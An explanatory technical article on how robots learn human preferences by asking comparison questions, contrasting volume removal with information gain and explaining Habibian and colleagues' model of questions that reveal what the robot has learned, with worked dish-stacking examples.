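# How a Robot Can Ask Questions That Both Gather Information and Show What It Has Learned

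## What passes between a robot and a person when the robot asks a question?

In active preference-based learning, a robot learns how a person wants a task done by showing them a few possible movements and asking which is best. It uses each answer to revise its estimate of what the person wants. The method is called "active" because the robot chooses the questions itself. It suits tasks where the right behaviour is a matter of taste. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. Different owners may want it to move at different speeds and keep different distances from obstacles. Comparing movements is also easier for people than demonstrating or scoring them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that many people struggle to demonstrate the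 movement they want with a many-jointed arm, and struggle just as much to put a number on how good a movement is.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that such questions can mislead a person about what the robot has learned. In their main example, a robot arm puts away dishes. The person wants it to stack the dishes, and to carry them close to the table so that they survive a fall. From earlier answers, the robot has learned where the dishes go but not how high to carry them, so it shows the person two movements and asks which is better. In one, the arm stays close to the table and stacks the dishes. In the other, it stays high above the table and, as a result, does not stack them. The person's choice gives the robot evidence about height. But after seeing the arm fail to stack the dishes in one of the movements, the person may well conclude, wrongly,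 that the robot is still confused about stacking too.

### The reward and the robot's belief

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete movement of the robot. The robot describes each trajectory by its features, f(ξ), which are properties it can measure. The dish case needs two features, stacking distance, which is how far from the stack the dish ends up, and height, which is how far above the table the arm carries it. Both range from 0 to 1. A stacking distance of 0 means the dish is on the stack, and a height of 1 means the arm carries it as high as it can.

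The reward is a trajectory's score in the eyes of the person. Habibian and colleagues, like most of the field, make it a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ)

With two features, this is the stacking weight times the stacking distance, plus the height weight times the height. Only the preference weights θ differ from person to person. A negative weight means the person wants less of a feature, and a large weight, positive or negative, means the feature matters a lot to them. The robot can measure the features but does not know the weights. By convention, θ has length 1, because doubling every weight would not change anyone's ranking of the trajectories.

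A weighted sum is a simple way to describe what somebody wants, but it always favours one end of a scale. It cannot express a preference for a middling height unless the designer adds a feature for it, such as distance from the middle. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses this form for robot arms that carry knives and coffee cups past people, adding up each feature over the trajectory.

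Since the robot does not know θ, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values, which is the robot's belief. In the dish example the belief holds only two candidates, at equal odds: θ = (−0.8, −0.6), a person who wants the dishes carried low, and θ = (−0.8, +0.6), a person who wants them carried high. (The person in the story is the first of these, but the robot cannot tell.) Real systems let θ vary continuously and approximate the belief with a large sample of candidates; two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Four trajectories, at the corners of the feature scales, have these rewards:

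| Trajectory | Stacking distance | Height | Reward if the person prefers low | Reward if the person prefers high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, stacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High, stacked | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Low, not stacked | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| High, not stacked | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Both candidates assign a penalty of 0.8 for leaving a dish off the stack, at either height. The robot "knows" about stacking only in the sense that every candidate it still considers plausible includes this penalty. The two candidates favor opposite heights by equal amounts.

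### What the robot takes from an answer

A question Q is a set of trajectories, usually two, and the answer q is the one the person picks. Suppose the robot shows the two stacked trajectories, low and high, and the person picks low. Because people sometimes choose by mistake, this one answer doesn't prove that the person prefers low, so the robot needs a model of how reliable an answer is.

The usual one is a noisy choice model, in which the person tends to pick the option with the higher reward, and does so more reliably the wider the gap between the two. For a pair of trajectories the probability of picking the first is

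P(q = ξ₁ | Q, θ) = exp(β R(ξ₁, θ)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁, θ)) + exp(β R(ξ₂, θ))]

β sets how consistent the person is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats it as a measure of the person's rationality. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the better one. Psychologists have studied models of human choice for about a century. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Thurstone's 1927 work and calls the two-option version by its common name, the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

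In the dish example with β = 1, a person who prefers low has rewards of 0 and −0.6 for the two trajectories. By the formula, this person picks the low trajectory with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65. A person who prefers high picks the low trajectory with probability of about 0.35. With β = 5, these probabilities would be about 0.95 and 0.05.

The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer:

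P(θ | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, θ) × P(θ)

Both candidates start at 0.5. The answer "low" multiplies the first by 0.65 and the second by 0.35, which gives 0.325 and 0.175. Dividing each by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, leaves the robot 65 percent confident that the person prefers low. The robot has learned only a little, because at β = 1 people often pick the option they like less. The belief after each answer becomes the starting point for the next. If two more questions of the same kind get the same answer, the robot's confidence rises to 77 and then 86 percent. These percentages assume that each answer is independent, and they may be too high because somebody who has misread a question once may well misread it again.

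People also need a way to decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues allow the answer "About Equal" and add a parameter for the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. Habibian and colleagues use the same formula for the answer "I don't know". With their setting of the parameter, if two trajectories have exactly equal reward, the formula gives a 46 percent chance of "I don't know" and a 27 percent chance of each trajectory. In the question about the two stacked trajectories, a person who prefers low and one who prefers high are equally likely to answer "I don't know", so that answer would leave the robot at even odds between the two preferences.

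It is fair to question how far to trust the noisy choice model, although it is convenient and lets a robot keep the right hypothesis after a wrong answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that researchers should look for alternatives, and mentions one that marketing researchers already use widely, in which the value of each option varies randomly and the person picks the option with the highest value. A more practical concern is that the formula makes mistakes likely only when two rewards are close, yet a person may overlook a feature altogether. Merker and colleagues address this by giving each feature its own β, which drops to zero when the person is not attending to that feature. A robot that applied a single β to an inattentive person would infer a preference from a choice that the person made for other reasons.

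The same arithmetic applies to the case's opening question, in which the low trajectory stacks the dishes and the high one does not. A person who prefers low trajectories picks the low one 80 times in 100. A person who prefers high trajectories still picks the low one 55 times in 100, because the high one leaves the dishes off the stack. After hearing "low", the robot is therefore only 59 percent sure that the person prefers low trajectories. With these numbers, the robot would learn more, on average, from the pair that differs only in height.

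A robot might ask the muddled question partly because it may have no clearer one to choose. Habibian and colleagues produce trajectories for their arm by adding random noise to a starting movement, then pair the results at random. The robot chooses from these pairs, which may not include one that varies height and holds stacking fixed. The muddled question may also be chosen because a standard rule selects the question with the highest information gain, meaning the largest expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about θ, and does not account for how the question looks to the person watching.

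### What the person takes from a question

The robot therefore learns about the person's preferences from the answer, while the person infers from the question, rightly or wrongly, what the robot has learned. By the time the person answers, he or she has already formed a view of the robot from watching the trajectories.

Habibian and colleagues base their account of the second direction on earlier work in cognitive science, which suggests that people naturally read goals and plans into the way a robot moves. Because a question consists of robot movements, they expect people to read it the same way. They hypothesize that the person takes the robot to be unsure about any feature that differs between the options and sure about any feature that stays the same in all of them. In the dish question where both trajectories stack the dishes, the person would conclude that the robot is sure about stacking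 but unsure about height, which is correct. In the one where only the low trajectory stacks them, the person would conclude that the robot is unsure about both.

The person is also uncertain about what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a second probability distribution, the human's belief about the robot, alongside the robot's belief about what the person wants. They compress what the robot has learned into a short learning summary, which consists of the features of the behaviour the robot would now choose and how sure it is of each. A revealing question is one the robot chooses in order to make the human's belief accurate.

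Most earlier research did not use this second distribution. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, a later survey by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), observes that people who teach a robot interactively do pick up some idea of what it has learned, but as a by-product of methods designed for fast learning. The robot's speed of learning is not all that matters, because the person makes decisions based on what he or she thinks the robot knows.

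One such decision is what to teach next. A person who believes the robot is still unsure about stacking will keep teaching it stacking. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) describes a household in which one family member teaches a robot where the utensils go on Monday, another corrects its placement of the mug on Thursday, and the first then returns and teaches the mug again. Unlike in the dish case, the teachers choose the examples and the robot asks no questions, but the wasted teaching also comes from an out-of-date belief about what the robot knows.

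The person must also decide when to stop answering questions and whether to deploy the robot (let it work unsupervised), but they cannot see the robot's belief. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, note that teachers have to infer what a robot has learned from its behaviour, and may not recognise that it has learned anything until that behaviour changes noticeably. The person could instead deploy the robot repeatedly and watch, but this shows only parts of what it has learned and, if the robot is handling dishes, may break some. Stopping too early leaves the person with an arm that carries plates at the wrong height, while stopping too late means they spend time on questions the robot no longer needs to ask. Habibian and colleagues then used a real arm and a stacking task to test whether better questions help people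 make this decision.

A robot can announce that it is ready once its belief has narrowed to a single candidate, but it cannot check that candidate against what the person actually wants. It has only the person's answers to go on, and the person may have got several wrong or changed their mind since. In the dish example, a few careless answers would leave the robot confident that it should carry the dishes high. The person could correct this at once, before any dishes fell, if the robot's behaviour revealed the mistake.

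## How does a robot choose the question that teaches it most?

A robot arm that can make a thousand different movements can pair them into almost half a million questions, but a person will answer a few dozen at most. The robot therefore scores each question, asks the one with the highest score, updates its belief from the answer, and scores the questions again. Planning the whole series in advance would be better in principle, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. So the robot looks only one question ahead, and how it calculates the score matters a great deal. Volume removal was a popular choice for several years, but a flaw in it led Bıyık and colleagues to propose information gain instead.

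### Volume removal

In Sadigh and colleagues' method, the robot treats the preference weights a person might have as a space of hypotheses and asks the question it expects to remove the largest volume of that space. In driving simulations, the robot composed the trajectories for each question itself, within the limits of how a car can move. It found the right reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions or did not compose their own trajectories.

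If people never made mistakes, the best question would be the one that cuts the remaining possibilities in half, as in a game of twenty questions. Bıyık and colleagues show that a real person may not be able to answer that question reliably. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. The robot could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds, so the person will guess.

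The same flaw appears in the mathematics. Under the noisy choice model no answer rules out a hypothesis completely. But when the robot applies Bayes' rule, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, and the "volume removed" is the shortfall. Averaged over the possible answers, it comes to

volume removed = 1 − Σ P(q | Q)²

where P(q | Q) is the robot's forecast of answer q, averaged over its belief, and the sum runs over all the answers. With two options, the highest possible value is one half, and the robot reaches it whenever it considers the two answers equally likely.

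A question's two answers can be equally likely because the candidates disagree about which one the person will give, or because every candidate predicts a random choice. The question is useful only in the first case. Suppose the robot shows the same movement twice. Whichever one the person picks, Bayes' rule halves the probability of every candidate. This removes half the volume, but rescaling restores it, so the robot's belief doesn't change. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question made of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score.

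Volume removal nevertheless did well in earlier experiments. The proposed explanation is that the search for the highest-scoring question tends to get stuck on lower-scoring ones, which are often better questions. Allowing the answer "About Equal" also helps, because identical trajectories then no longer get the top score. The margin is small, though. With the chosen setting for the smallest difference a person can perceive, an identical pair still scores 0.64, while the maximum with three possible answers is 0.67.

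### Information gain

Information gain measures the robot's uncertainty after the rescaling, so a loss of probability that every candidate shares counts for nothing. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Even odds between two possibilities amount to 1 bit, odds of 95 to 5 to about 0.28 bits, and certainty to 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the robot's belief now, minus the entropy it expects to have after the answer:

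information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | Q, q)]

In the dish example, the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer low or high, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose it shows the two stacked trajectories, one low and one high, to a fairly reliable person (β = 5). Either answer makes the robot about 95% sure of the person's preference. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.28, so the question provides 0.72 bits of information.

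Bıyık and colleagues rewrite the same quantity in a form that explains why it leads to easier questions:

information gain = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, θ)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty the person would have when answering if their weights were θ, averaged over the robot's belief about θ. A good question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give without much hesitation. For questions with two options, volume removal gives the same ranking as the first term alone, since both depend only on how close the robot's forecast is to even. Only the second term therefore makes the two methods rank these questions differently. With it, a pair of identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible.

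The calculation takes about as much work as volume removal. The robot draws a sample of preference weights from its belief (Bıyık and colleagues use 100). For each question on its list, it works out how likely a person with each set of weights would be to give each answer, then averages over the sample.

The table gives both scores for four questions about the dishes and for a pair of identical trajectories. Each option is a stacking distance followed by a height. All the figures are calculated from the two candidates above with β = 5.

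| Question | First option | Second option | Chance of picking the first, if the person prefers low | Chance of picking the first, if the person prefers high | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| D | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
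| Identical | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Question C is the dish equivalent of choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. It tests the right feature, but the two heights are so close that a person who prefers low heights would pick the higher one 35% of the time. Volume removal gives C as high a score as A, while information gain gives it less than a tenth of A's score.

Question D is the muddled question from the start of the dish example, in which only the low trajectory stacks the dishes. If the person picks the high one, the robot is almost certain that they prefer high, because someone who prefers low would pick it only one time in a thousand. But the robot expects that answer only about one time in seven. The other answer leaves the odds at 58 to 42 in favor of low, so the robot is hardly more certain than when it started.

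Under the belief used here, A teaches the robot almost five times as much as D, although D closely resembles the question that Habibian and colleagues call the most informative one in their version of the dish example. But D can be the most informative question if the robot is also unsure how much stacking matters compared with height. Suppose the two candidates are θ = (−0.96, −0.28), a person who cares mostly about stacking and slightly prefers low, and θ = (−0.28, +0.96), a person who cares mostly about carrying the dishes high. In D, the first would pick the low, stacked trajectory and the second the high, unstacked one, both with little hesitation. D is then worth 0.89 bits and A only 0.58, and no other pairing of the four corner trajectories is worth more than D. Both people want the dishes stacked, so it is fair to say that the robot knows where the dishes go, but not whether the person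 would give up stacking to have them carried high.

D would also do very well if the robot were unsure whether the person wanted the dishes stacked at all. But then somebody who concluded from the question that the robot was confused about stacking would be right.

A question's value also depends on how reliably the person answers. At β = 1, the value of A drops to 0.06 bits and that of D to 0.05, so the robot learns little from either, and the muddled question is nearly as good as the clear one.

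### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car sharing the road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) that reaches for something among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 sets of preference weights at random, one for each simulated user, and had the robot choose from 500,000 randomly generated questions. They measured learning by how closely the weights in the robot's belief pointed in the same direction as the true ones. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, with or without the answer "About Equal". It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning answers that went against the simulated user's own preferences:

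| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Car | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

These figures are the average number of wrong answers per simulated user. When "About Equal" was available, users chose it about 11 times under volume removal and between 6 and 9 times under information gain. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from how hard the volume removal questions are, because information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than questions picked at random. Information gain's advantage over random questions must therefore come mainly from how much the robot learns from each answer.

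In the user study, 15 participants answered questions about the car and the tossing robot in simulation, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that people could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched two trajectories, one based on what each method had learned about them, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

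The samples are small, but the results agree with the mathematical predictions. The last result is the most persuasive because it concerns the behaviour people actually got. Two features of the design probably made the results look better than they otherwise would have. Participants had no "About Equal" option, and volume removal does worst without one. They also ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, which most owners of a household robot will not have done. The ratings cover how easy the questions were to answer, but not what people thought the robot had learned.

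### Effort, and when to stop

In the formula, a question is "easy" if one option has a clearly higher reward than the other, but people can find questions tiring for other reasons. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that a robot that selects questions purely for its own performance can make the teacher's job difficult, so that the teacher slows down or makes more errors and the training gets worse. They designed a strategy that tries to keep the workload low by considering how each question follows from those before it. They compared it with uncertainty sampling, a standard strategy in which the robot asks about whatever it is least sure of, and with a hybrid of the two, first in simulations and then with 26 people who taught a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work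 people felt they were doing.

The doctoral thesis *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), which includes this study, concludes more generally that efficient questions may not be the best ones when teachers can make mistakes and are not always available. The second term of information gain accounts for teachers' mistakes, but it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the question being asked. A person who has to switch from height to speed and back may make mistakes that comparing rewards would not predict.

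Bıyık and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a cost from the information gain of each question. The cost can stand for the time an answer takes, or for how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot should stop asking when even the best remaining question has a cost greater than its information gain. In the dish example, asking A a second time would bring only 0.16 bits, because the robot has already learned most of what it needs from the first answer. If the designer sets the cost of an answer at 0.2 bits, the robot should ask A once and then stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a robot that maximises information gain minus cost. In simulation, after they tuned the costs on one group of 100 users, the robot stopped close to the best moment for another 100. The proof doesn't determine the cost, so the designer still has to decide how many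 bits a minute of somebody's time is worth.

A robot that looks only one question ahead can still learn fairly efficiently, because volume removal and information gain are both submodular, meaning a question adds less the more questions the robot has already asked. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes volume removal's theoretical guarantees to this property, and Bıyık and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for information gain. They show that a robot picking one question at a time needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible series to obtain 95 percent of the same information. The proof assumes a finite list of questions and ignores errors from sampling.

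### Larger models of what people want

Information gain remains a standard tool in 2026, but researchers now apply it to rewards with far more parameters than two or three weights. When a neural network calculates the reward, the robot needs a sample of plausible networks instead of a sample of plausible weights, which is much harder to obtain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a method that makes it practical to draw this sample and calculate information gain from it. Merker and colleagues instead shape the robot's starting belief so that the robot asks about the features that still need resolving.

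There is also evidence that choosing questions by information gain is not always the fastest way to learn. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares how many questions three methods needed to reduce the error in predicting preferences to 10 percent. Random questions needed 958, mutual information (another name for information gain) needed 563, and a method called Boundary Lookahead needed 413. Boundary Lookahead includes mutual information in its score but concentrates on the region where the model cannot yet predict which of two outcomes the person would prefer. The paper's explanation is that, when there are many features and few answers, plausible models may make very different predictions about outcomes far from anything the person has judged. Information gain can favor questions about those outcomes, even if the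 answers reveal little about the preferences that matter.

The dish example has a mild form of this problem. If the robot had to tell apart a person with θ = (−0.8, −0.6) and one with θ = (−0.6, −0.8), information gain would still reward it for finding out which person it had, even though both want exactly the same thing, dishes stacked and carried low. Random questions still did worst by a wide margin, and the relative advantage of choosing questions actively grew when answers were noisier. The reduction in questions is large, but it comes from a simulation, and hundreds of questions are more than most people would answer.

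### Why two very different questions can score the same

Questions A and B in the table have the same score, but they would look very different to someone watching the robot. In each question the arm moves once low and once high, but it stacks the dishes both times in A and neither time in B. A person watching B might reasonably wonder whether the robot had learned anything about stacking.

The tie is exact, and it follows from the linear reward. The noisy choice model uses only the gap between the two rewards, and with a weighted sum this gap is

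R(ξ₁, θ) − R(ξ₂, θ) = θ · (f(ξ₁) − f(ξ₂))

The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' features. In both A and B, that difference is 0 in stacking distance and 1 in height. Each option in B gets a penalty of 0.8 for leaving the dishes off the stack, and the two penalties cancel. They would cancel with any other stacking weight too, so the tie holds whatever the robot believes, even if it is completely certain about stacking. Adding the answer "About Equal" doesn't break the tie either, since the probability of that answer also depends only on the difference.

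The robot therefore has no reason to prefer A or B, and may ask whichever comes first on its list. On a long list of random trajectories, exact ties will be rare but near ties will be common, and a tiny advantage in height can lead the robot to choose a pair in which both movements leave the dishes in the wrong place. This is why Habibian and colleagues say that a robot focused on height will vary the height whether or not it stacks the dishes correctly, and why people may find its questions arbitrary.

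Making questions simpler would not solve this. In one of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues use a cost that is lower for questions in which one feature differs much more than any other. D would have a higher cost because stacking and height both change. But this cost also depends only on the difference between the options, so it is the same for A and B. A more flexible reward could break the tie, for instance if the person cared less about height when a dish would end up off the stack anyway. Information gain would then favour whichever question produced the more useful answer, which might be B. With the linear reward, the robot could always choose A over B without losing any information, but it would need a score that takes into account what both options have in common.

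## How can a question show what the robot has learned?

To choose question A over question B, the robot needs a model of what a person will conclude from watching each one. Roboticists had built such models well before Habibian and colleagues applied the idea to questions. The earlier models dealt with the simpler problem of how a robot should move so that an onlooker can tell where it is going.

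### Movements that show a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that robots working alongside people must plan their movements differently because predictability and legibility can conflict. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose two objects stand side by side and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. The predictable movement goes straight there, but at first the hand could just as well be heading for the object on the left. The legible movement bends out to the right, which lengthens the path but makes the goal clear much sooner.

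Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Each trajectory has a cost, such as its length, and the observer considers costlier trajectories exponentially less likely. After seeing the start of a movement, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the possible goals:

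P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

Bending to the right would be a wasteful way to reach the object on the left, so the observer soon considers that goal unlikely. To move legibly, the robot looks for the trajectory that maximizes the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far the robot may depart from the predictable movement because, in their user studies, some exaggeration helped but too much confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

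*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) extends this approach from a single goal to the whole reward. In its example, a self-driving car shows a future passenger how it drives. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the dish example, but here the car knows the weights and the passenger has to infer them. The car always drives optimally for its weights, so it can only choose which situations to show. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, but if another car is in the lane they need to enter, the cautious one brakes and merges behind it while the aggressive one speeds up and cuts in. The car chooses the situations that most increase the passenger's belief in its true weights.

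This requires a model of how the passenger infers the weights. An exact reasoner would discard every set of weights for which the driving was not perfectly optimal. One well-chosen example out of 21,216 possible situations was enough for such a reasoner to identify the weights. Huang and colleagues doubted that people are so precise, so they also modelled approximate reasoners, who keep any set of weights that would produce driving close enough to what they saw. They then showed different sets of examples to people online and asked them to pick out the car's driving style in new situations. After excluding people who had not paid attention, they had answers from 161 people.

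The most successful model judged closeness by the distance between the two paths on the road. Examples chosen for this model taught people significantly better than the single example chosen for the exact model (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than random situations (p = 0.23). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it would always merge in front. They did worse on the missing manoeuvre than people who had seen neither. These errors suggest that people expect the robot to do only the kinds of things they have seen it do. When the car had to show every type of manoeuvre at least once, its examples worked better than random ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, before any correction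 for the number of comparisons), so the evidence for the whole method is modest.

### What a revealing question adds

In both cases, the robot has a definite goal or set of weights to convey. A robot that is still learning also needs to convey how sure it is, and it can't do that with a single movement. If it carries a dish low, the person can't tell whether it has learned that low is right or is trying one of several possibilities. The robot needs to show at least two movements so that the person can see what varies and what stays the same.

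To put this into mathematics, Habibian and colleagues start with the learning summary, z*. For each θ in its belief, the robot finds the trajectory ξ_θ with the highest reward. It then takes the mean and the standard deviation of the features of these trajectories, giving each θ as much influence as its probability warrants:

μ = mean of f(ξ_θ),  σ = standard deviation of f(ξ_θ),  z* = (μ, σ)

The means describe what the robot would do, on average, if deployed now. The standard deviations show which parts of that behaviour are still uncertain. In the dish example, the best trajectory for a person who prefers low is low and stacked, with features (0, 0). For a person who prefers high, it is high and stacked, with features (0, 1). If the robot considers both preferences equally likely, stacking distance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard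 deviation of 0.5. So z* = (0, 0.5; 0, 0.5), with the means before the semicolon and the standard deviations after it. The summary contains only two numbers per feature, however many candidates the robot considers. Habibian and colleagues say that their method would also work with other summaries.

Summarising behaviour has the advantage of leaving out uncertainty that would not change what the robot does. If the robot cannot tell θ = (−0.8, −0.6) from θ = (−0.6, −0.8), both standard deviations are still 0, because it would behave the same way for either person.

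The summary can also leave out uncertainty that does matter. For example, the robot may not know whether the person would give up stacking to have the dishes carried high. As long as it can do both, it would stack the dishes for either candidate, so z* is the same as in the original example. The doubt appears in z* only if the robot has to choose between the two. If it could not stack a dish after carrying it high, the candidate who cares mostly about height would want the high, unstacked trajectory, and z* would become (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5).

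### How the model scores a question

Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to look like the behaviour it has learned. They summarise a question in the same way as the belief, by the mean μ_Q and standard deviation σ_Q of each feature across the options. With two options, the mean is the midpoint and the standard deviation is half the gap. The probability that a robot with learning summary z would ask question Q is then

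P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The squared term in double bars is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two summaries. A perfect match gives exp(0) = 1, and the value falls as the summaries differ more. The person cannot see z, so they use this formula in reverse and believe most strongly in the values of z that resemble the question. The robot knows z*, so it searches its list for the revealing question, which is the one that would lead the person to give z* the highest probability, and asks it.

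For a person with no earlier questions in mind and no prior opinion, the best question is the one with the highest likelihood at z*. The table gives these likelihoods, before rescaling, for the questions from the dish example. Each pair of numbers is a stacking distance followed by a height.

| Question | First option | Second option | Question mean | Question standard deviation | Squared distance from z* | Likelihood |
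|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.37 |
| C | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| D | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Identical | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A and B had the same information gain, but A matches z* exactly and B gets the lowest score in the table. The model breaks the tie through the means. The options in B differ only in height, so a person who looked only at what varies would correctly conclude that the robot is unsure only about height. But neither option stacks the dishes, so in the model the person concludes that the robot is sure the dishes belong somewhere else. D does better because one of its options does stack them. Ranking D above B seems reasonable, since a robot that looks confidently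 wrong is probably more alarming than one that looks confused.

C scores almost as well as A, which is harder to accept because someone who sees two nearly equal heights might well think that the robot has settled on a middling height. The formula penalizes poor pairs only lightly because the features run only from 0 to 1. Even the worst possible pair, which shows the same unstacked movement twice at one end of the height scale, scores 0.22.

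In the noisy choice model, β sets how sharply a person distinguishes between options. This formula has no such parameter, so the features' units determine how sharply the scores differ. If the designer measured both features from 0 to 10 instead, every squared distance would be a hundred times larger and C would score about one in nine million. A would still come first, but the enormous gap would matter a great deal once the robot weighs this score against information gain. Stretching the scale of just one feature would also make that feature count for more than the other.

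### What the person remembers

A person usually sees several questions in a row. Habibian and colleagues assume that he or she keeps the last k of them in mind. They take this from research in economics, game theory and human–robot collaboration, which suggests that when two partners adapt to each other, each goes by what the other did recently. They also assume that the person treats the robot's knowledge as constant over those k questions. This isn't true of a robot that learns from every answer, but it means that the model can ignore the answers and use only the questions:

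b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

Here b_H is the person's belief about the robot, P(z) is their prior belief, and Q₁ to Q_k are the last k questions. The formula gives the belief only up to a constant factor, and the effect of memory depends on how the designer handles that factor.

Suppose the person starts with no opinion, so that P(z) is flat, and the robot rescales the belief so that it adds up to 1 over all possible values of z. Let s₁ to s_k be the summaries of the remembered questions, each consisting of a mean and a standard deviation for every feature, and let s̄ be their average. Multiplying the likelihoods adds up the squared distances, and this sum splits into two parts:

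Σ‖s_j − z‖² = k‖s̄ − z‖² + Σ‖s_j − s̄‖²

The last term does not contain z. It lowers the probability of every z by the same factor, and rescaling removes it, which leaves

b_H(z) ∝ exp(−k‖s̄ − z‖²)

This is a bell curve centred on s̄, the average of the last k question summaries. That average is therefore the person's best estimate of what the robot has learned, and the person is more confident in it when k is larger. To show what it has learned as clearly as possible, the robot should ask the question that brings this average closest to z*, which may not be a question that resembles z* itself.

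Habibian and colleagues illustrate the learning summary with a robot that is sure about stacking and has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for height. Considered alone, the best question for this robot would show two stacked trajectories at heights 0.2 and 0.8. But if k is 2 and the robot has just asked question C, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1 for height, it should now ask question A, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The two average to 0.3, which matches the robot's own standard deviation. If the robot learned nothing from the answer, its best next question would be C again, and it would keep alternating between the two.

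The correction can produce odd questions. In the original dish example, suppose a fairly reliable person (β = 5) answers A by choosing low. The robot is now 95 percent sure that the person prefers low, and z* becomes roughly (0, 0.05; 0, 0.21). The best match from a single question would be two stacked trajectories at heights 0 and 0.26. But with k = 2, the person still remembers A, which makes the robot look much less certain than it is. The best correction is to show the low, stacked trajectory twice. That would bring the average down, but the person might wonder why the robot was offering a choice between two identical movements.

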